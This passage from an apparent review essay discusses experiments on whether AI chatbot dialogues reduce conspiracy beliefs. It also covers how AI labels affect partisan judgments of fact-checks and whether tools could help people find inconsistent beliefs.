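The published figures later needed correction. In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, which Phelan summarised in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. According to the notice, the analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the article described them, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The authors posted corrected data that September as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected data contain complete before-and-after ratings from 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average fall in belief is still about 20%.

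Independent experiments are more reassuring than that reanalysis, which the authors did themselves. Brendan Nyhan, one of the two researchers who reported the backfire effect, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

### Believers who care most

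Costello and colleagues also asked how important the theory was to each person's "personal beliefs or understanding of the world". Among people who gave the highest rating, the conversation lowered belief by 5.8 points, less than half the average effect in either study. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4 points. A second analysis, which used machine learning to estimate effects for people with different profiles, estimated a median fall of 9.7 points for those who called their theory "extremely important". Importance therefore seems to reduce the effect of the conversation but not eliminate it.

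But the question does not measure loyalty to a group. Someone might build their whole worldview around a theory about ancient aliens without knowing anyone who shares it. Another person who rarely thinks about election fraud might know that they would lose friends if they doubted aloud that it happened. Only the second person has the motive Kahan calls identity-protective.

When Costello and colleagues considered political orientation, religiosity, education and other characteristics together, only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions were consistently associated with larger effects, as the Bayesian critics of motivated reasoning would expect. Even so, the median estimated fall in belief among people with minimal trust in AI was 9.8 points. These participants may have moved towards the chatbot's position because it gave them arguments as well as a conclusion, and they could check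 those arguments without trusting it.

### Facts, manners and the messenger

Evidence is only one part of such a conversation. The chatbot is also courteous and writes at great length, and people may find it less embarrassing to concede a point to a machine than to a relative. To find out which features mattered, *Just the Facts* (2026) randomly assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The effect persisted when participants knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they were asked to debate it, when the model offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when its messages were concise. In an earlier version of the paper, the effect vanished only when the model was told to persuade people without presenting any counter-evidence. The November 2026 version says more cautiously that this instruction "substantially reduced" the effect.

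The same study found that reasoning-based tactics were the only ones that statistically accounted for belief change, and that participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's evidence. This is weaker support than the comparison between versions, because people may not know why they changed their minds, and few would want to say they had been flattered into it. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, also changed their beliefs more. The conversation may therefore work best on people who already reason the way it is meant to encourage.

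Another experiment tested whether the effect depends on people believing they are talking to a machine. The 955 participants in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* held either a conspiracy belief or some other unfounded belief. All of them talked to an AI model, but the researchers told some that it was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone. Belief fell in every condition, with no significant differences between conditions.

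A small difference could still have gone undetected. A study on medical topics, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, suggests that the AI label may sometimes be a handicap. Neither result supports the idea that people change their minds because they see a machine as uniquely neutral or authoritative.

### Theories only a few days old

If chatbots change beliefs mainly by presenting evidence, they should be less persuasive when little evidence exists. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited people within about a week and a half of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 who held them about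 the second. Half of the participants discussed their suspicions with one of Google's Gemini models. The rest either chatted about cats and dogs or read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event.

Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking conversation reduced belief in the participant's own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump study and 7.5 in the Kirk study. That is roughly half the effect for older theories, as expected if the amount of available evidence matters, though different participants and models could also explain the gap. The list of facts lowered belief by only about one point. Its information was solid, but it did not respond to each reader's reasons or make an argument, and the experiment cannot show which omission mattered more.

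Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence and reasoning than it does with classic conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how much remained unknown, asked the participant questions, and recommended credible sources. These responses can still give people reason to be less confident in an elaborate plot, but they don't provide facts that contradict it. "Counter-evidence" therefore has to include pointing out that a theory lacks good evidence. The conversation did not increase trust in the official explanation of the Trump attack, perhaps because there hardly was one. In the Kirk study, it did increase trust in the official explanation, compared with the chat about pets.

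Models are also less reliable about recent events. In 34 conversations after Kirk's death, the chatbot told participants that he had not been murdered. A model without up-to-date information can argue against a true claim as fluently as against a false one.

The spillover to other theories was less consistent here than in the 2024 experiments. Two months after the first attack on Trump, a second gunman was discovered on his property. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this incident would be hidden from most people. But after a mass shooting at a Michigan church two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, the debunking group was no less conspiratorial about the shooting than the others. The group scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted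 for who had returned to the survey.

### Prejudice and party

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old and closely tied to religious, ethnic and political identities. Rabb and colleagues had 1,224 Americans who endorsed one of these theories talk to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or take part in one of two comparison conditions. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to an unrelated chat, about the same as the reduction for the theories in the 2024 experiments. It was somewhat less effective among those who were most antisemitic or believed most strongly in such theories.

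Average warmth towards Jews did not change in the whole sample. Among the 266 people who were unfavourable at the start, it rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. This is some evidence that correcting a false belief can weaken a prejudice based on it, although it comes from a subgroup.

The effect also faded more than in the 2024 experiments. Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of it remained after about five weeks. In the debunking group, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4, then rose only to 70.3. Most of the apparent decay occurred because belief also fell over those weeks in the control group, which received no debunking. Measuring only the treated participants would therefore have overstated the chatbot's effect at follow-up.

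Claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election are a closer test of identity-protective reasoning, because believing them is strongly associated with one party. Participants in the 2024 experiments who chose to discuss election fraud lowered their belief by 10.6 points relative to the control group. *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports two later experiments, run before the 2024 election, with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed such claims. In one condition, the model tailored its information to the participant's reasons. In another, it contradicted the participant but was instructed not to use counter-evidence or reasoning.

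The tailored information reduced participants' confidence in their own statement about the election by only about 4 points, compared with the bare contradiction in the first experiment and a chat about pets in the second. In the samples the researchers had specified in advance, the reductions were smaller, at 2.4 and 3.1 points. The information did not change affective polarisation in the first experiment.

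Party loyalty is a more plausible reason for the weak result than inattention. All the participants were Republicans defending a claim that favoured their party, and their 2020 candidate was running again. They might also have distrusted a chatbot more on this subject than on the death of John F. Kennedy, and the experiments do not separate loyalty from distrust. Inattention remains possible because Hopkins and colleagues recruited through Lucid, a survey supplier whose respondents tend to pay less attention, but Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by 11 points in an earlier Lucid sample with a mixture of theories.

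A University of Maryland thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, found no detectable change after a similar conversation. But its treatment group had only 15 people, too few to reveal a 4-point effect.

### Did people really change their minds?

Participants who have just spent eight minutes with a chatbot that disagrees with them can easily guess what the researchers hope to see, and some may report a weaker belief out of politeness. Rabb and colleagues tested this with a third condition, in which participants were told that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory but were given no arguments against it. Their belief fell by about 4 points relative to participants who had an unrelated chat. This social signal alone does not explain the further 9-point drop among participants whose chatbot argued against their belief.

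The check is useful but incomplete, because a single message puts less pressure on a person than a long, friendly exchange. Other results also count against politeness as the main explanation. Telling people that the AI meant to change their minds did not alter the effect, and politeness could explain the effect two months later only if participants were still giving polite answers then.

The election experiments are harder to interpret. In the second one, bare contradiction lowered belief that fraud had changed the result. The drop was 3.3 points in the sample specified in advance, slightly more than with tailored information. Only tailored information reduced participants' confidence in their own statements. A little compliance could account for much of an effect of 3 or 4 points, but compliance is a much less likely explanation for a fall of 13 or 17.

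Another problem is that the samples were paid survey participants willing to type out their beliefs for a researcher, and they may be more open to argument than people who attend rallies or run a conspiracy channel. Some also left when the argument began. In the Trump study, 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with three from the chat about pets and none from the group that read the list. To account for this, the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how the conversation would affect people who would refuse to start it.

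Outside the experiments, Costello's team put the chatbot on a public website, and Dollman (2025) examined the visitor data in *Debunkbot Analysis*. The site attracted more than 30,000 visitors in about four months, but most never finished a conversation. Those who did were mainly highly educated Democrats, very different from the people that campaigns against conspiracy theories usually hope to reach. Of those who finished, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change, and 17% became more certain. The most common pattern was a certainty rating of 100 both before and after the conversation. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the 17% were reacting against the chatbot, joking, or using the scale carelessly.

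### What this means for motives

Costello and colleagues think their results cast doubt on theories that explain conspiracy belief mainly through needs and motives. If people believed mainly because they wanted to, tailored facts should have had little effect, especially when the belief was important to them. Yet belief fell and stayed lower, even though the model mostly offered evidence and alternative explanations and made little attempt to satisfy psychological needs in another way. They conclude that people are generally willing to update when the evidence is good enough, but accept that motives may still play some part in forming and maintaining these beliefs.

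Most participants, however, still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false. After the conversation in the first study, 27.4% of the treatment group had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

We can use Bayes' rule to estimate roughly how much weight participants gave to what they read. Someone whose belief in the theory fell from 82.3% to 67.4%, the averages in the antisemitism study, treated the conversation as a little over twice as likely to occur if the theory was false as if it was true. A denial without reasons, from a source they thought was right 69% of the time, would have moved them just as far. This seems a small adjustment after several rounds of detailed rebuttal.

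A motive could have held them back, but so could reasonable caution. The chatbot was arguing for one side, and a skilled advocate can find something to say against almost any claim, so a rebuttal alone proves little. The caution is warranted, since Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that a model told to argue for conspiracy theories can increase belief in them.

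The results are strong evidence against the view that facts cannot change believers' minds. They are much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning as Kunda described it, because she accepted that strong counter-arguments can overcome a person's motive for keeping a belief. On her account, a belief should be hardest to change when a person strongly wants to keep it and can easily find more arguments for it. Both conditions plausibly applied to Republicans discussing the 2020 election, whose beliefs changed least.

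## Do people judge an AI source with less partisan bias?

Republicans who discussed the 2020 election with a chatbot may have resisted its evidence out of party loyalty or distrust of the chatbot. Distrust should be easier to address, since a different source can present the same evidence. If partisans discount evidence because they associate its source with the other side, they should discount it less when the source seems nonpartisan. AI systems looked promising as such a source because many people seem to apply a "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are objective, accurate and free of ideology.

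Suppose a Republican voter hears a rumour that a Democratic senator took a bribe, and thinks it is 50% likely to be false. She then reads a fact-check that calls it false. She believes the fact-checkers favour Democrats, and would call such a rumour false 90% of the time if it were false and 60% of the time if it were true. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her confidence that the rumour is false rises only to 60%. If the rumour were about a Republican senator, she would expect the fact-checkers to call it false 40% of the time if it were false and 10% of the time if it were true. The ratio would be 4, so the same verdict would raise her confidence to 80%. She expects an AI system to call a rumour false 80% of the time if it is false and 20% of the time if it is true, whichever party it concerns, so that verdict from the AI system would raise her confidence to 80% in both cases.

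Her 20-point gap reflects only what she expects of the fact-checkers, but a motive to reject unwelcome evidence could produce the same gap. Kunda argues that people need a justification for dismissing such evidence. "The fact-checkers are biased" is a convenient one, and it is harder to use against a machine. If an AI label narrows the gap, the source must matter, but we still can't tell whether distrust or a motive caused the gap.

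### The same text under different labels

In *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, Wischnewski and Krämer (2022) gave people a short article for or against gender-neutral language, a polarising subject in Germany. The byline named either a human journalist or a news algorithm, although a human had written both articles. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, authentic and believable the article was. The analysis covered 394 people who had an opinion on the subject.

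When the byline named a human, participants rated an article they agreed with about 1.4 points higher than one they disagreed with. When it named an algorithm, the gap was about 0.7 points. The gap shrank because the algorithm byline reduced participants' trust in articles they agreed with. Wischnewski and Krämer had expected it to increase trust in articles participants disagreed with, but it did not.

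That may still be an improvement. People with no opinion on gender-neutral language trusted the articles about as much as people who disagreed with them did, so the bias seemed to come from readers placing too much trust in articles they agreed with. The AI byline reduced that excess trust but didn't make readers more receptive to the other side's arguments.

Later experiments applied the idea to fact-checks. *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process* (University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, 2023) describes one by Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang. Democrats and Republicans read an invented Facebook post containing misinformation about one of the parties, then a fact-check saying the post was false. A label attributed the fact-check to human experts, a crowd of users, an AI system, or experts working with AI. Participants rated how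 accurate, trustworthy, unbiased and objective the fact-check was.

The researchers measured partisan bias as the gap between participants' ratings of corrections that cleared their own party and those that cleared the other party. Participants gave lower ratings to corrections that cleared the other party, but the gap was significantly smaller when the label named AI or a crowd instead of human experts. When the label named experts working with AI, participants who firmly believed that AI is fair showed much less bias than the others. Participants judged the crowd's fact-checks with less bias even though they considered them the least reliable, so people can judge a source even-handedly without trusting it much.

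*How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang, 2023) found the same pattern for corrections about COVID-19. *Fact-checking in the age of AI* (Moon and Kahlor, 2025) compared AI and human labels on corrections of false, politically slanted posts about climate change, nuclear energy and COVID-19. Partisan bias was again smaller under the AI label. *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, another summary from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, reports that participants also placed less trust in false stories that helped their own party after an AI fact-check refuted them. This is better evidence of a benefit than a higher rating for the fact-check, because it measures trust in the false story itself.

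These experiments showed that a label can affect partisan bias, but they are less independent than they appear, because Moon worked on all three fact-checking studies. They also mostly measured how credible people found a correction, and someone might rate an AI fact-check as fair but still believe the rumour.

### Weaker results from other teams

Other researchers have found that an AI label makes a correction only slightly less effective, but they have not found that it reduces partisan bias much. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) describes three experiments with 3,978 participants. Fact-checks still helped people tell true claims from false ones when they knew that AI had been involved.

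The benefit may also depend on the reader's politics. *Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label on Perceived Accuracy* (2022) tested labels from an algorithm, other users and professional fact-checkers on false posts about COVID-19. All three made the posts less believable to liberals, but they worked for conservatives only under some conditions. *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026), from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes two experiments by Shan, Thatcher and Wattal with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both and gave more weight to the reputation of the outlet that published the story. If AI is more persuasive to only one side, it could widen the gap between the parties' beliefs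 even while making the average belief more accurate.

Readers may also respond to the sources an AI cites, not just to the AI label. *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking* (Zhu, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports an experiment with 682 Americans, whose judgments of an AI verdict, and of the AI itself, still depended on which side the false story favoured. When the story favoured the participant's own side, the correction worked better if the AI cited a source from that side. As with the election forecasts in *The New York Times* and on Fox News, people may give extra weight to a statement that goes against its source's usual leaning, perhaps more than they give to the apparent neutrality of the AI quoting it.

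On less divisive subjects, labelling a source as AI seems to matter little. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between an "expert AI" label, a "policy expert" label and no label. The participant's party made no difference either. The policies were deliberately non-polarising and left little partisan bias for an AI label to reduce, so this result does not contradict the fact-checking studies. It does count against the idea that the machine heuristic makes AI more persuasive in general, as does *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, in which a human label was nearly twice as effective as an AI one.

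### Choosing whom to ask

Outside experiments, people usually choose their sources, so a source that people judge fairly can do little good if partisans never consult it. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports three studies of how people choose sources. In a nationally representative sample of 1,054 Americans, people preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. Another 284 people chose between AI and partisan advisers in a political fact-checking task with incentives. They preferred AI to advisers from the other party (d = 0.47) and, less strongly, to advisers from their own (d = 0.23), although they recognised that all were equally competent. Here d is the difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

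The preference for AI over one's own side is more surprising, because people who mainly wanted to hear that their party was right should have chosen a fellow partisan. Laura Globig, one of the researchers, suggests that participants knew human advisers might be biased. In the third study, 277 people sorted shapes, a task with no political content. They also preferred AI to advisers from the other party (d = 0.19), but not to advisers from their own. Participants across the studies therefore seem to have distrusted their own side when politics could distort its advice, as someone with an accuracy goal would.

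The researchers also modelled how participants reached their decisions. In the model, the preference for AI arose because participants selectively accumulated evidence against the partisan advisers while deciding, not because they favoured AI from the start. They may therefore have preferred AI largely because they found reasons to reject the alternatives.

People browsing for news, however, treat an AI outlet much like one from the other side. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans pairs of Facebook posts in which the outlet, author, subject and political slant varied at random. Half the participants picked the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half picked the one they would rather read. People chose posts from an outlet on their own side as more trustworthy 64% of the time, compared with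 41% for an outlet called "AI News" and 40% for an outlet on the other side. For reading, the figures were 58%, 45% and 42%. Even people who generally trusted AI rated AI news no better than news from the other side.

Part of the penalty could be due to unfamiliarity, since "AI News" was invented and its competitors were Fox News, MSNBC and CBS. But people were also 11 percentage points more likely to trust a post when it named a human author instead of an AI one. The difference between the two sets of results probably has more to do with the task. AI's apparent neutrality is useful to someone checking a disputed fact, who wants an impartial adviser, while someone scrolling through headlines may want a familiar voice, an interesting story or good news about their party.

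People's preference for neutrality is also less evident when AI systems have political sides. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT-5.1, using system prompts to give one a left-leaning persona and the other a right-leaning one. Each searched news outlets from its own side. In one experiment, 293 people saw examples of those outlets and chose a chatbot. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning chatbot, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. Participants had no neutral option, so their choices do not show that people would reject one.

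Yet the chatbots' slant had little effect on whether people accepted their verdicts. In the other experiment, 412 people used both chatbots and rated their trust in headlines on a five-point scale. On average, trust rose by 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly called a headline true and fell by 0.78 when it correctly called one false. Most participants recognised which way each chatbot leaned, but this mattered only for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. Trust in those headlines rose less if the chatbot also seemed distant. A source may not need to seem neutral to correct people, as the title of *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) also suggests.

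### When people hear that the AI is against them

An accusation that a chatbot is biased against users' party is a stronger cue than a slant they infer from a list of news outlets. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such an accusation in an experiment with 2,144 Americans, who each held a view that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists. Some thought, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and others that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which tried to persuade them of the consensus view and was instructed to remain truthful.

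Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. The control group saw a blank waiting screen. A second group read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The fourth read the same claim, along with facts about OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, includes the wording. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. All of these facts were true, and the researchers made Altman look like an opponent of either party by choosing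 which ones to show.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, by 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning, and by 0.86 after the warning about Altman. The Altman warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the shorter one by 23%. The general warning made almost no difference.

The stronger warning also made complete changes of mind less common. Among participants who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34.4% of the control group ended the conversation no longer agreeing with it at all or having switched to the economists' position, compared with 22.1% of those given the stronger warning. Still, nearly three-quarters of the average effect remained, which fits He and colleagues' finding that people accept verdicts from chatbots on the other side.

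### Why people argued back

DiGiuseppe and Robison had considered in advance two reasons a warning might reduce persuasion. People who knew the chatbot was biased might stop paying attention to save effort, in which case they would write less. Or the warning might activate party loyalty, and people would dismiss the chatbot's evidence or come up with arguments against it.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative, or more dismissive. They combined about 60 comparisons per transcript into a score. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more than the control group. They showed little sign of being more dismissive, although the measure of dismissiveness was less reliable.

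Producing objections takes effort, so lower effort cannot explain this pattern. The pattern resembles how Taber and Lodge's students treated arguments they disliked. But a careful reader with no wish to protect a party might also question a biased advocate more closely. People who were unconvinced for some other reason would also have had more to argue about, so the arguing could be a result of the failed persuasion rather than its cause.

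On economic topics, a chatbot can argue against the side it supposedly favours. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then argues against rent control, a policy usually associated with the left. A Bayesian who cared only about the direction of the bias would find the argument more convincing after the warning, just as a conservative outlet is more convincing when it debunks a conservative rumour. DiGiuseppe and Robison took account of whether the misconception matched the participant's party and found that the warnings still reduced persuasion. This suggests that participants were reacting to the source as an opponent rather than working out which of its claims to doubt.

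The general warning to treat AI systems as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth" had almost no effect, but people became harder to persuade when they heard that the AI was biased against their own side. These results don't fit well with the alternative explanation, that people concluded a partisan source is careless about everything.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in the warnings' effect between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less hostility towards the other party. This fits a partisan motive less well, because if people were protecting a political identity, the warnings should have had the greatest effect on those with the strongest identities. However, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. On balance, the evidence favours a partisan motive over lower effort, but it does not rule out ordinary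 distrust.

As AI becomes a partisan issue, more people will hear such warnings outside experiments. Donald Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while activists on the left have started a "QuitGPT" campaign. Researchers have found political slant in models' answers, so some accusations of bias are partly true. In the control group, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The partisan warnings raised that suspicion in both parties, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

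The warnings also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20 for the stronger warning). This could matter more than the 28% loss of persuasion, because a chatbot cannot correct people who won't use it. But the study tested one short warning before one conversation. The effect could be larger after years of hostile campaigning, or smaller among people who regularly use a chatbot and find it helpful.

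### Better reasoning or another shortcut?

If partisans judge an AI's corrections more evenly than a human expert's, their beliefs depend less on whose side the evidence helps. That meets one of the criteria for success, but they may not have learned to judge evidence better. They may have replaced the rule "trust my side" with "trust machines", and their old bias could return when the next correction comes from a human. *Facts Over Partisanship* similarly describes party labels as a shortcut that people who want the truth may use to pick credible sources.

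Nobody has time to investigate every claim, so shortcuts such as trusting a source that seems neutral can be reasonable. This shortcut helps only if seeming neutral is a good guide to being accurate, because whether it is wise to defer to a source depends on how often the source is right. Suppose someone is 50% confident in every headline before consulting a chatbot, and moves to 80% confidence in whatever the chatbot concludes. Without the chatbot, their Brier score is always 0.25 (lower is better). If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, following it improves their average score to 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64, or 0.10. If it is right only 60% of the time, their average score is 0.28, and they would have done better to ignore it. They break even if it is right 65% of the time.

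Participants in He and colleagues' experiments often could not tell when their chatbot had made a mistake. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point, as much as it rose after a correct verdict. When it wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other. These smaller increases suggest that people did not believe everything they read, but their trust still moved in the wrong direction. The chatbots were right about 80–91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline, so deferring to them was usually a good policy. It might not have been a good policy if the chatbots had not been instructed to consult professional fact-checkers where possible.

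Trust based on apparent neutrality is also easy to undermine, since a few true facts about a company's founder can make its product look partisan. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who generally trusted AI were not detectably less affected by the warnings. Participants saw no record of ChatGPT's past accuracy, the kind of feedback that overcame partisan distrust in the source-learning experiments.

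## Can AI help people find and correct inconsistent beliefs?

A chatbot that presents evidence helps only people who trust it enough to listen. A tool that checks whether someone's beliefs are consistent needs less trust, because the user supplies the beliefs and can follow the logic. The tool also does not have to settle who is right about a disputed question, since if beliefs are inconsistent, at least one of them needs to change whatever the facts are.

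An AI tool for finding inconsistent beliefs would first ask what the user believes about a topic and how confident they are in each claim. It would work out what those answers imply about a related claim, then ask how confident the user is in that claim. If the new answer conflicted with the earlier ones, the tool would show them the conflict and let them decide which belief to change.

### A worked example

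Suppose Clara's party has introduced a policing policy in her city. She is 90% sure that the policy cuts crime, and 80% sure that if it does, recorded crime will fall next year. But when the tool asks how likely recorded crime is to fall next year, she says 50%.

Each answer sounds reasonable by itself. Together, however, her confidence in the policy and in the link between the policy and the figures implies a 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, chance that the policy works and recorded crime falls. Crime might also fall for some other reason, so her forecast should be at least 72%. The rule behind this is the law of total probability, in which the vertical bar means "if":

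P(fall) = P(fall | works) × P(works) + P(fall | fails) × P(fails)

Clara has not said how likely crime is to fall if the policy fails. Since that probability must be between 0 and 100%, the last term adds between 0 and 10 percentage points, and her forecast has to be between 72% and 82%. She can remove the conflict by changing any one of her three answers:

| | Policy cuts crime | Recorded crime falls if it does | Recorded crime falls |
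|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's answers | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Less confidence in the policy | 62.5% or less | 80% | 50% |
| A weaker link | 90% | about 44–56% | 50% |
| A higher forecast | 90% | 80% | 72–82% |

She could also make several smaller changes. For example, answers of 80%, 75% and 60% are consistent with each other. The 62.5% in the table is an upper limit because it assumes that crime cannot fall without the policy. If Clara thinks there is a 30% chance that crime will fall even if the policy fails, she would have to lower her confidence in the policy to 40% to keep her forecast at 50%.

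The conflict could cost Clara money. If she bet according to her answers, she would pay 72 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the policy works and crime falls. She would also sell, for 50 cents, a ticket worth $1 if crime falls for any reason. Someone who took the other side of both bets would gain at least 22 cents, because the ticket they bought from her pays out whenever the one they sold her does. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used these guaranteed profits to show that language models' forecasts are often inconsistent. A checking tool should therefore leave the arithmetic to ordinary software.

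### Which belief gives way

Clara would probably find it hardest to lower her confidence in the policy, since that means doubting her party. It is easier to weaken the link, and she might do so by pointing out that a successful policy could encourage more victims to report crimes, so the recorded figures might not fall. This argument is reasonable, but it also lets her keep believing in the policy even if next year's figures don't fall.

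Suppose again that she sees a 30% chance that crime will fall if the policy fails. If she keeps the link at 80%, her forecast should be 75%, and if crime then did not fall, Bayes' rule would lower her confidence in the policy from 90% to 72%. If she instead weakens the link to about 52% to keep her forecast at 50%, the same result would lower her confidence only to 86%.

Her choice would not prove that she had a motive, because people often change if-then rules even when they have nothing at stake. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave 62 people contradictions about everyday matters. One contradiction involved the rule that worried people find it difficult to concentrate. When participants explained a contradiction, 83% of the classifiable explanations changed a rule rather than a fact, perhaps by adding that some worried people cope well.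 In a second experiment, participants received such an explanation from a source described as trustworthy, and 86% of revisions went beyond changing a fact. In a third, 67% of revisions changed more beliefs than consistency required.

A researcher could test for motivated reasoning by asking Democrats and Republicans to repair the same inconsistent answers, while varying which party had introduced the policy. If people weakened the link mainly when their own party was responsible, a general preference for changing rules could not explain the difference.

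Any of the repairs would make Clara consistent but could make her less accurate. If she raises her forecast to 75% and crime does not fall, her Brier score for that forecast worsens from 0.25 to about 0.56.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set has a lower, and therefore better, total Brier score however things turn out. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that a carbon tax will cut emissions and a 50% chance that it will not. Changing these to 60% and 40% improves the total from 0.34 to 0.32 if the tax works, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it does not. But someone who wants the tax to work may keep the 70% and cut the other figure to 30%, which lowers the total to 0.18 if the tax works but raises it to 0.98 if it does not. Only some consistent sets guarantee an improvement, and a user who protects a favourite belief may not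 choose one of them.

Inconsistency may still be a useful warning of error. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier language models obeyed the law of total probability, and reported that persistent violations were a sign of error. If the same is true of people, they could use a conflict between their beliefs to identify which subjects to look into, but not which belief to give up.

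### From checking logic to asking questions

Few, if any, published experiments have tested a tool like this on people's own political beliefs. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the closest working system, which checks the beliefs of AI agents in a simulation about such things as their location and resources. A language model translates an agent's written beliefs into formal logic, and a program called Clingo searches them for contradictions. The model then explains any contradiction in ordinary language so that the agent can revise and resubmit its beliefs. The system shows that software can carry out these steps, but not how a political partisan would respond.

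Translation would also be harder with people. When Clara says that the policy "cuts crime", she may mean violent crime, while the official figures include shoplifting. A tool that missed the difference would wrongly flag a contradiction, so it would need to confirm what she meant by each claim before checking it.

In a looser approach, a chatbot questions people about their beliefs without calculating anything. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two preregistered experiments on this approach, with 5,000 participants in total. The registration, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), describes a Socratic dialogue, in which a language model mainly asks open-ended questions about a participant's argument and gives no answers or opinions of its own.

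In the first experiment, participants rated their position on whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns, on a scale from −5 to +5. According to *Beyond argumentation*, Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than writing a reflective paragraph, talking to a model about emotions, or having a model correct grammar. The grammar comparison is especially useful because those participants also used an AI system but got no help with their reasoning.

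The second experiment, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification, compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, which makes it less likely that they had only changed their answers on a scale. The effect was largest for abortion, the issue on which the parties had agreed most at the start. It was concentrated among people who had low confidence in their position, were easily influenced by political elites, or had little contact with the other party.

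The analysis of the transcripts linked moderation to greater consideration of other perspectives, but not to better arguments. A participant might, for example, have thought about how a gun law would affect someone in a different situation without finding any contradiction in their own view. If the questions had worked by exposing faulty logic, participants' arguments should have improved. The transcripts cannot establish the cause as firmly as random assignment can, but they give little support to the idea that Socratic chatbots work by helping people find inconsistencies in their beliefs.

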